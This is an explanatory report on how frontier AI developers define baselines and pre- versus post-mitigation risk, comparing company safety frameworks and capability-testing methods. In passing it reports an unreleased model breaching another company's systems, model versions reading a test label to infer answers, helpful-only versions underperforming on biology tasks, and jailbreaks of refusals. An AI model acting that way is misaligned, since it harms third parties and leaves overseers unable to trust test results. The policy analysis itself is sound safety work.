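# Choosing the baseline in frontier AI risk assessments: with or without safeguards, and compared with what

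## What do pre-mitigation risk, post-mitigation risk and baseline mean?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Safety frameworks usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in unintended ways, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). That report surveys practice at the six large developers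 that then belonged to the Forum, an industry association.

The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The frameworks have since grown longer, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some still lacked quantitative thresholds.

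Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI then requires stronger security and stronger protection against misuse before release. At a higher threshold, the company halts development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

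A threshold of this kind describes what a model can do, whereas older industries limit the risk itself. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Frontier developers mostly use a model's abilities as a stand-in for such limits. To get from ability to risk, an assessor needs a threat model (a specific account of who could use the model to cause which harm, and by what steps). The assessor must also decide whether to count the model's safeguards and what the world would be like without the model.

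### One subtraction, two choices

When a developer describes how much risk its model adds, it is making a subtraction:

added risk = R(world with the model, safeguards on or off) − R(baseline world)

R is the risk in a given state of the world. In the simplest case, it is the probability of one specified harm over a specified period. When harms differ in severity, R has to weight the probability of each by its severity. The "world with the model" contains the new model and everything else that exists at the time, including rival models.

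A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, limiting who gets access, or securing the model against theft. Developers often call these measures "mitigations". Pre-mitigation risk is the risk the model would pose if its safeguards were absent or had failed. Post-mitigation risk is the risk that remains when safeguards are in place and working.

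The baseline world, or counterfactual baseline, is the situation without the model. Nobody can observe it directly once the model is released, so the assessor has to choose a baseline and estimate its risk. A fixed-date baseline includes only the tools available in a stated year, such as 2021 or 2023. A moving baseline includes whatever tools and models are available on the day of the assessment. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also lists human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. The review of company policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies were inconsistent in specifying whether their baseline includes modern AI.

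An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is

- 0.01% in a world with only the tools of 2021,
- 0.04% in today's world, where rivals' models are available,
- 0.10% once a new model joins them without safeguards,
- 0.05% once the new model joins them with safeguards.

How much risk does the new model add? In percentage points:

| | Baseline: tools of 2021 (0.01%) | Baseline: today's tools and rivals' models (0.04%) |
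|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards off (0.10%)** | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| **Safeguards on (0.05%)** | 0.04 | 0.01 |

All four answers are correct, so a developer who quotes 0.01 and a critic who quotes 0.09 may agree on every fact about the model.

The safeguards remove 0.05 points of risk whichever baseline the assessor picks, but the percentage by which they reduce the added risk depends on the baseline. They cut the added risk from 0.09 to 0.04 (56%) measured against 2021, and from 0.06 to 0.01 (83%) measured against today's world. A percentage reduction therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline the developer subtracted.

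Of the 0.04 points in the lower cell of the 2021 column, 0.03 come from rivals' models, which had already raised the risk from 0.01% to 0.04% before the new model arrived. The figure therefore measures the total increase in risk since 2021, and only a quarter of that increase comes from the new model. To find how much the new model alone would add to the tools of 2021, the assessor would need a fifth number, the risk in a world with those tools and the new model but no rival models. This number can't be calculated from the four above. If an attacker needs just one good model, the new model alone might add nearly as much risk as all the models together. If models do more damage in combination, as Williams and colleagues think possible, the new model alone might add very little.

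The right-hand column corresponds to marginal risk in the narrow sense, the risk a model adds to what other available AI models already pose. (Ziosi and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for a difference from any chosen baseline.) Assessments using this measure still need to specify which models the baseline includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a baseline with current AI in it could include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. The paper also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented example, the safeguarded model raises today's risk by a quarter. Readers may disagree about whether that is a lot, but they can compare the absolute increase of 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000 per year, with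 a limit.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline by breaking a scenario into steps and estimating each step without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. It then estimates the same steps with language models in use. This works for cyberattacks, which have a long record. It works less well for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because there is no history of that happening without AI. The baseline risk without AI is then zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The choice of baseline still matters, because a baseline that includes rivals' models has a risk above zero, since those models might escape control too.

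Real assessments rarely contain four percentages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and where numbers exist, they often come from consulting experts. Williams and colleagues say a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody can estimate the probability of the catastrophe, which is a decent reason for developers to compare risks. But "this model does not significantly increase risk" expresses the same subtraction in words, which makes it easy to leave out one of the terms.

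### Inherent and residual risk

Risk managers in other fields distinguished between risk with and without safeguards long before AI developers did. They call the risk before any controls "inherent risk" and the risk that remains after them "residual risk". The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* illustrates this with water running through a filter. The water above the filter is the inherent risk, the filter is management's controls, and the smaller pool below is the residual risk.

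Pre-mitigation risk, also called inherent risk, is useful to estimate even though people are exposed to the risk that remains after safeguards. *Take another look at inherent risk*, from the FAIR Institute, a professional body for quantitative risk analysis, names two common uses. Inherent risk helps an organisation decide which parts of its business to assess first, and it gives analysts a starting figure, which they adjust for the effectiveness of the controls to work out residual risk.

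Practitioners use the terms "inherent risk" and "residual risk" every day without an agreed definition. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as concepts on which most mature safety-critical industries rely. But according to *Inherently Confusing*, by the consultancy Risktec, neither term appears in ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, or in several well-known engineering standards. Risktec also reports that some practitioners even count existing controls as part of inherent risk.

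### How nuclear safety analysts switch controls off

US nuclear safety makes this distinction much more exactly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (DOE-STD-3009, 2014) gives contractors a method for analysing accidents at facilities that handle radioactive material but are not reactors, such as waste stores and processing plants. Under the current version, contractors first do an "unmitigated" analysis of what an accident would do if the controls failed, then a "mitigated" analysis of the same accident with the controls working. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lists clearer rules for these evaluations among the major changes from the 1994 version.

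In the unmitigated analysis, the contractor takes an initiating event, such as a fire, and assumes that active safety systems like fire suppression and ventilation filters do nothing. The contractor also assumes that no operator intervenes, and ignores administrative rules such as limits on the amount of combustible material.

An analysis that leaves out safeguards can still assume some protections. If an assessment shows that a container would survive being dropped, the analyst may assume that it holds. The analyst may also assume a cap on the amount of radioactive material in the building, provided the cap is itself a formally designated control. Without assumptions like these, the accident would make no physical sense. But if a passive barrier prevents significant consequences in the analysis, the contractor must give it a formal safety classification and maintain it accordingly.

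The arithmetic makes the switch visible. The amount of harmful material that an accident sends into the air is a product of five factors:

release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leakpath factor

The damage ratio is the share of the material that the accident affects. The airborne release fraction is the share of the affected material that gets into the air, and the respirable fraction is the share of the airborne material made of particles small enough to inhale. The leakpath factor is the share of the airborne material that escapes from the building. For the unmitigated analysis, the contractor must set the leakpath factor to 1, as if there were no filters. The mitigated analysis may use a lower value if the contractor can justify it.

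In an invented example, a person at the site boundary would receive 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) with the factor at 1. The filters let through 1% of what reaches them, so the mitigated dose is 0.5 rem. The Department classes 25 rem or more to a member of the public as a high consequence, so the unmitigated dose shows that the facility needs a safety-designated control, and the mitigated dose shows that the filters are sufficient. If the analyst had credited the filters from the start, the dose would have come out at 0.5 rem and the filters would have looked unnecessary. Nobody would then have been obliged to keep them working, even though the low dose depends on them. The Department similarly says that assuming combustible limits at the outset would circumvent the process for choosing controls.

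Likelihood gets the same treatment. The unmitigated likelihood of an accident is generally that of the initiating event, with no discount for the chance that a preventive control would have stopped it. For a fire that follows an earthquake, the analyst uses the likelihood of the earthquake. A low likelihood does not normally excuse the contractor from having controls, either. An accident whose consequences exceed the threshold requires a safety-designated control even if the analyst ranks it "extremely unlikely", meaning between one in 10,000 and one in a million per year. (There is an exception for operational accidents where such controls are impractical or too costly, but it takes a full quantitative risk assessment under a plan that the Department has approved.)

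OpenAI's first framework (2023) made a similar division, in which pre-mitigation risk was meant to guide security and the development of safeguards, and post-mitigation risk was meant to track the net result. I think the analogy with nuclear safety is limited, because earthquakes do not become more frequent when a plant's filters are off, whereas people who want to misuse a model may try more often once they learn that it complies. An AI assessor who switches off the safeguards therefore has to make a new estimate of the number of attempts. The nuclear method also has no counterfactual baseline. The contractor compares the dose with a fixed figure, without subtracting what a neighbouring plant might release.

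### Is "no safeguards" a meaningful condition?

Some risk analysts think inherent risk is a bad concept. In *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, Rachel Slabotsky describes clients who had assessed the "inherent" risk of a scenario and then struggled to make sense of it. They had meant to assume no controls but had excluded only some of them. To exclude them all, they would have had to imagine a company that hires without interviews or background checks and has no locks on its doors. Almost any scenario looks dire in such a company. The resulting number is arbitrary whether the analyst assumes this absurd company or leaves some controls in without saying so.

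Jack Jones, who created the risk model that Slabotsky uses, has suggested redefining inherent risk as the current level of risk with existing controls in place, and residual risk as whatever remains after adding more controls. These definitions suit a firm deciding whether to buy another control, but they don't help it decide which existing controls it must not lose, which is the purpose of the unmitigated nuclear analysis. An AI developer who adopted them would count refusal training as part of the starting point, and so could not learn from the exercise how much depends on that training. Jones later offered a way to keep the "no controls" definition for a ransomware attack, by setting the probability at 100% and the loss at either the whole value of the company or the sum of the worst-case losses. This method is definite, but it gives every such scenario the same probability, so it can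 rank them only by the size of the loss.

An assessor can define pre-mitigation risk by naming the controls that are assumed to be off, without having to imagine a world with no controls at all. Slabotsky's own remedy is similar, since she wants analysts to state explicitly which controls they include, and DOE-STD-3009 shows that a regulator can write such a list. For an AI model, "pre-mitigation" most naturally means that the developer's safeguards are off while society's defences, such as police and vaccines, stay on.

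Naming the controls removes the ambiguity, but it does not make two assessments comparable. Suppose the safeguards in the invented example are refusal training and account monitoring, and the yearly risk is 0.07% with only the monitoring switched off. The model then adds 0.03 percentage points to today's baseline with monitoring off, and 0.06 with both safeguards off. Both figures are well defined, but a careless reader could take either as the only pre-mitigation risk.

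Some measures are hard to classify as either safeguards or properties of the model. For example, if a developer removes dangerous biology texts from the training data, the model may never learn the material. One possible answer is to follow the nuclear rule for passive barriers. An assessor would leave the measure on only if there is evidence that it would survive the scenario being assessed, such as an attacker supplying the missing texts, and would then treat it as something the developer has to maintain.

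## Do company thresholds count safeguards?

Most frontier developers ignore safeguards when they judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold (pre-mitigation risk), but count them when they decide whether to release it (post-mitigation risk). Companies differ over what they accept as evidence that safeguards work, and over whether safeguards must be ready before they train a model further or use it internally.

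### OpenAI's two scores

Under its initial framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to score each model twice in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Both scores would use the same tests and the same scale of low, medium, high and critical. The pre-mitigation score would come from testing versions without safeguards, including some with extra training for the particular misuse, and the post-mitigation score from testing the model with its safeguards in place.

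Three rules followed from the scores:

- OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below.
- It could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation score was high or below.
- It had to strengthen security against theft if the pre-mitigation score was high or critical.

The security rule ignores safeguards because, as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out, anyone who gets hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. Refusal training does little to reduce the harm a thief could do, so the company has to protect the weights according to what the model can do without that training.

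OpenAI illustrated the scheme with a scorecard for an imaginary model. The model scored medium for autonomy without safeguards, partly because it could complete some freelance jobs online with assistance. With safeguards, its success rate on those jobs fell to zero and its autonomy score to low.

This method works only for safeguards that change a model's answers in a test. OpenAI listed restricting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, and said it might be enough to bring a model back down to medium. But a trusted biologist and a terrorist who type the same question get the same answer, so rerunning the test can't show how much the restriction helps. It also can't show the value of monitoring accounts, which may stop someone misusing the model only after several successful requests.

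Refusals have the opposite problem, since they can look better in a test than they are. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic calls the 2023 plan "totally inadequate" because safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, but users can jailbreak the model (word requests to get around its safeguards). That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did intend to look for the worst case with safeguards on, using the best techniques it knew. But biology questions are designed to measure what a model can tell people about biology, so to find out whether its refusals hold, a company needs people who spend their time attacking them.

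### From two scores to two reports

OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score in version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025. Under version 2, OpenAI first writes a Capabilities Report, based on tests of a model variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The company decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the model's results with the other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more study.

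If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also considers a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work, and it assesses the remaining risk. The group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

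The threshold also determines when safeguards must be ready. A model that reaches the High threshold needs them before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The High threshold has exceptions. A model with High cyber abilities also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, while a model with High ability to speed up AI research has to meet only security requirements.

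The main gain was that OpenAI could match the evidence to the safeguard. It can now argue that refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitoring catches misusers before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy, and each claim needs a different kind of test. The critic agrees that version 2 is clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. Version 2 also has far more on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. The 2023 text had one sentence on them. However, the critic doubts that the behavioural tests OpenAI now suggests could expose a model that was hiding its intentions.

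The biggest loss was the fixed ceiling. "Medium" had a published definition in each category, so an outsider who saw the post-mitigation score could check it against the rule, but "sufficiently minimize" has no such definition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The critic objects that the standard "doesn't really say anything", because anyone would want the risk sufficiently minimised at any level of capability. The critic's argument is stronger. Version 2 lists the kinds of evidence OpenAI's staff should collect, which is useful, but it doesn't specify how much remaining risk is too much.

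OpenAI also weakened its promises about outside checks. In 2023 it promised that qualified third parties would audit its scores and the corresponding safeguards. Under version 2, it brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them. The critic calls the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

A smaller loss is that outsiders can no longer see a model move up through the levels, because OpenAI removed the low and medium ones, saying they played no part in its operations. The critic also complains that version 2 hardly mentions forecasting, although OpenAI still promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

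Neither the 2023 version nor version 2 makes any level of ability a permanent reason to stop development. In 2023, a model that was critical without safeguards could continue in development if safeguards brought it down to high. Under version 2, development halts at Critical only until suitable safeguards are in place.

In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework also sorts models into tiers by ability, but OpenAI may approve further development, internal use and release if the residual risk is "within acceptable levels". OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce the risk, but the same passage does not specify what happens to development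 or internal use when the risk is unacceptable.

### Anthropic's move from required safeguards to risk reports

OpenAI acknowledged that its two reports paralleled an earlier update to Anthropic's policy. Up to version 2.2 (May 2025), that policy tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which are groups of required safeguards. A model's capabilities determined which level's safeguards Anthropic had to have in place. The third level, for example, includes filters for dangerous content, special access for trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

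Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. The thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still mostly describe what a model can do, such as significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, Anthropic now states what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry count safeguards. For the weapons threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic lists some measures this will probably require, but a developer that has them must still make the argument. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

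Anthropic does commit to publishing Risk Reports, in which it explains how its models' abilities, the threat models and the active safeguards fit together, and assesses the absolute risk that remains. It also explains why it does or does not believe that the benefits of training or deploying the models justify that risk.

This is closer to what the public wants to know than a list of required protections, but it is harder to check. Under version 2.2, an outsider could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the corresponding protections were in place. Under version 3.4, the outsider has to judge Anthropic's arguments about how well the protections work and whether the benefits are worth the remaining risk. A model with more residual risk than its predecessor could pass if Anthropic thought its benefits had grown even more, which a fixed limit on risk would not allow. Anthropic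 recognises part of the problem. It warns that actors may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate, and aims to have outside experts review its reports.

At least one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on safeguards. Its threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for subterfuge. A company could therefore stay below this threshold by limiting what its AI can access. Limits on access are a safeguard by most definitions, so an assessor who cited them again as a reason for low residual risk would be counting them twice.

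### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google is the most explicit about leaving safeguards out. It defines its Critical Capability Levels as the levels at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Since April 2026 it has also had lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google uses the risk managers' terms from the previous section. It assesses inherent risk by testing what a model can do, applies safeguards, and then assesses residual risk.

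If a model reaches none of the levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable and does not require a residual risk assessment. If it reaches one, an internal body must find the residual risk acceptable before release. At a critical level, that body also needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is low enough.

These requirements apply less fully before release. For misuse, Google does not require residual risk to be acceptable before internal use or further development. It relies instead on security for the weights and ordinary controls such as background checks. For models that could accelerate AI research, the requirement extends to "high-risk" internal use, but not to further development. Google can therefore continue training a model with dangerous abilities before showing that its deployment safeguards work, as long as it considers the security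 adequate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) keeps the two questions apart in the same way. It assesses capability levels for each kind of misuse and has a separate chapter on how well the misuse safeguards resist attack. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the framework's clearer sequence of steps but points out that the framework still relies on internal judgement and does not identify who can block a release.

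Meta follows a similar order under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced in April. The company typically starts by testing a version of the model without safeguards. Two executives use the results to rate the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower, and this rating determines which security and other measures Meta must put in place before it considers release. Meta then assesses the residual risk, usually by analyzing how much the safeguarded model would contribute to each threat scenario. One of the two executives decides whether to release the model.

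Meta also changed its wording on stopping development. In version 1.1, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model at the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in version 2 omits those words. Meta now writes that it would develop or deploy a model that substantially contributes to a threat scenario "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". Development still depends on safeguards, but Meta states less plainly what it would do if it could not mitigate the risk.

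xAI (2025) took a different route in its *Risk Management Framework*, where it set out to use quantitative thresholds. For loss of control, it would deploy a system only if the system's rate of dishonesty was below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. This criterion applies to the system xAI intends to deploy, so any training in honesty counts in its favour. It is easy to check, which is more than can be said for "sufficiently minimize". But in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Even if it did, a system that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI (2026) has since published another framework, which describes risk scenarios through behaviours such as deceiving users and abilities such as offensive hacking.

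Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft first screens models for capability, aiming to identify highly capable ones before the relevant risks emerge. It leaves less capable models to its general rules for AI.

| Framework | How the company judges the threshold | Condition for further development or internal use | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Two scores, with safeguards off and on | Development: post-mitigation score of high or below. Internal use: no separate condition | Post-mitigation score of medium or below |
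| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards off | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk during development at Critical, and before large-scale internal use at High for cyber | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk |
| OpenAI, May 2026 (legal compliance) | Tiers of ability | Residual risk within acceptable levels | Residual risk within acceptable levels |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability, and in some cases also access and use | Risk Report weighs the risks of training against the benefits | Risk Report weighs the risks of deployment against the benefits |
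| Google, April 2026 | Safeguards off | Adequate security. Acceptable residual risk only for high-risk internal use of models that reach an AI research or misalignment level | Adequate security and acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Meta, April 2026 | Safeguards off | Validated safeguards if the model substantially contributes to a threat scenario | Executive approval after a residual risk assessment |
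| xAI, August 2025 (loss of control) | Safeguards on | Outside the MASK criterion | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Screening by ability | Framework applies only to highly capable models | Framework applies only to highly capable models |

### How much does each design reveal about danger?

A threshold judged with safeguards off gives early warning, because a company can test a half-trained model's abilities months before it has built the filters and monitoring for the finished product. Some protections, especially security against theft, take a long time to put in place, so the company needs that time.

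But the threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a model will be in use. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a certain weapon, and that all of them would fail without AI. A company sets its threshold at the ability to help five of them succeed. Model A would help ten succeed without safeguards, so it crosses the threshold, and the company adds safeguards that stop 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded. That leaves 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. Model B stays below the threshold, so the company releases it without safeguards, and it helps two people succeed each year. Model B is therefore 20 times as dangerous as model A in practice, although only model A crossed the threshold.

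A release decision based on residual risk would get this comparison right, provided that the 99% is right. The remaining risk is

residual risk = risk without safeguards × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

When safeguards stop nearly all attempts, a small error in measuring the share they miss makes a large difference to the estimated residual risk. If model A's safeguards stop 98% of attempts instead of 99%, the residual risk doubles. If they stop only 70%, it rises to three successes a year, and model A is more dangerous than model B.

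Testing can't easily settle which figure is right. If testers attack the safeguards 100 times and get through once, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of attacks that get through is about 0.03% to 5.4%. Model A's residual risk would then lie between 0.003 and 0.54 successes a year. Even this range assumes that attackers resemble the testers and try only once each, but real attackers can keep trying and share what works.

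Ability tests also have errors, and these matter most just below the threshold, where a company may not have to do anything further. A test can show that a model can do something, but it's much harder to show that nobody could get it to. OpenAI accepts this and treats its results as a lower limit on what a model can do. The critic of version 2 replies that the whole purpose of such tests is to establish an upper limit, which requires a safety buffer, an allowance for the extra ability that better techniques might draw out. Google does set "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. In its legal compliance document, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is sensible, but it depends on the company being willing to question its own results.

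Using the two designs in sequence, as most companies do, is better than using either alone. The company learns from the ability test when to prepare, and from the residual risk assessment whether its preparation was good enough. But if it overlooks an ability, it may never assess the safeguards.

### Safeguards before release

A model's post-mitigation risk varies over its life because different safeguards operate at different stages. The filters on a public product may be absent from the tools that a company's own researchers use. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products. Low post-mitigation risk at release is therefore poor evidence of low risk during training or internal use.

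In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about release could not have prevented the breach. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It had since paused some training, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended the monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

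In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which designated a model as Critical for the first time on 1 September, still referred to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The August announcement promised this kind of coverage, but the *Preparedness Framework* itself still requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold.

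## How is a model tested without its safeguards?

Since most company thresholds leave safeguards out, a developer has to find out what its model could do for someone who had got past them. Testers call this elicitation, because they try to draw out the most that a model can do. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get from the model. Its testers do four things:

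- They use a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, often called "helpful-only".
- They choose the most capable settings.
- They give the model the best available scaffold, which is the software that supplies it with tools and lets it work through many steps.
- They train the model further if the expected attacker could do the same.

Reasoning settings matter because current models can reason about a question briefly or at length. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it tested the model's abilities at maximum reasoning effort and its safety in everyday use, such as conversations about mental health, at the lowest settings, because most use happens at those settings.

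Whether testers need to train the model further depends on who can get its weights. Anyone can train a model whose weights are public, so OpenAI did this itself in 2025 before publishing the weights of two models. Testers can skip this step for a model that stays on the company's servers, but this assumes that nobody will steal the weights. The result then describes a model without its refusals but still protected by the company's security, which is worth measuring as long as the company labels it that way.

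### Why a test result is a lower bound

OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound because people keep finding better scaffolds and prompting methods after the test. It therefore watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests when it finds any.

A test can also miss what a model can do by ending too soon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test in which Astra had to break into a widely used browser. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents, and human experts supervised it without offering any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. The build it broke into turned out to lack some of the released browser's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the released version.

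Scores can also be too high, so a result is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the test measures that ability. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks its memory of old flaws may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, some versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the test's software.

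OpenAI described the maximum-effort tests of GPT-5.6 as giving "an upper bound of capabilities", which can confuse readers. The tests show the most that the testers could get from the model at the time, and a better scaffold could later get more.

### Refusals that look like inability

A model scores zero on a question whether it refuses to answer or lacks the knowledge to. This was a problem in testing Astra, which refused more often on some biology tests than earlier models had.

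OpenAI handled it differently at its two biological thresholds. For the High threshold, which concerns help for novices, it scored Astra normally and then again with every refusal counted as a correct answer. For the Critical threshold, which includes helping experts create new threats, it also ran a helpful-only version on three of its four current tests. The results were:

| Test | Level that would suggest the threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct | Helpful-only version |
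|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (High) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | – |
| Published lab protocols (High) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | – |
| Hands-on "tacit" knowledge (High) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | – |
| Unpublished lab protocols (High) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | – |
| Effects of protein mutations (Critical) | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells (Critical) | 0.75 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
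| Evolution of a bacterial virus (Critical, lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | – | 12.58 |

On the test of tacit knowledge, the treatment of refusals decides the outcome. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, so Astra's 63.33% means 38 correct answers. The adjusted score of 90% means 54, so Astra must have refused or sidestepped 16 questions that it would otherwise have had to answer. There are at least three ways to treat those 16:

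- Count them as correct, as OpenAI does, and the score is 54 out of 60, or 90%.
- Leave them out, and the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%.
- Assume that Astra knew nothing and would have guessed among the four options, and the expected score is 42 out of 60, or 70%.

Astra falls below the 80% mark only if we assume it would have purely guessed on the questions it refused, which isn't very plausible for a model that got 86% of the others right. The assumption could still be partly true if the refused questions were also the hardest. OpenAI calls its adjusted score a conservative upper bound, which is fair for this set of answers but not for what Astra could do with better tools.

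SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, prefers to exclude refused questions. It measured 57.8% on the virology test, between OpenAI's two figures.

The helpful-only scores are close to the ordinary ones, and all are well short of the Critical levels, so the choice of version didn't affect OpenAI's conclusion. But the helpful-only version did slightly worse than Astra at predicting the effects of protein mutations. A tester can't assume that a helpful-only version differs from the released model only in its refusals, so OpenAI sensibly takes the better of the two scores.

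No test in the table has both an adjusted score and a helpful-only score, so readers can't check whether counting refusals as correct is a good substitute for removing them. OpenAI could find out by running the helpful-only version on the four High tests and publishing the results.

### Which version did the testers have?

Anthropic released one model under two names in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser filters, and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair also covers a helpful-only snapshot from earlier in training. The company used that snapshot for tests about known biological weapons, where refusals would have lowered the scores. It used the final Mythos 5.1 for automated tests about novel weapons, and for cyber tests with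 safeguards off.

Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable 5.1, the version that most people can use. When Fable's filters catch a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The filters fired consistently on all the cyber tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 and adds no uplift over it. This comparison considers Fable with its safeguards on and uses the company's own earlier model as the baseline. It holds for users whose requests the filters catch, so it depends on how hard the filters are to bypass. Anthropic thinks bypassing them is extremely difficult, though not impossible.

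Helpful-only versions also have weaknesses. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic judged that the underperformance did not significantly affect its conclusions. It had not directly compared this version with the final model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Comparing the two on a few harmless but difficult biology tasks would provide better evidence than this expectation.

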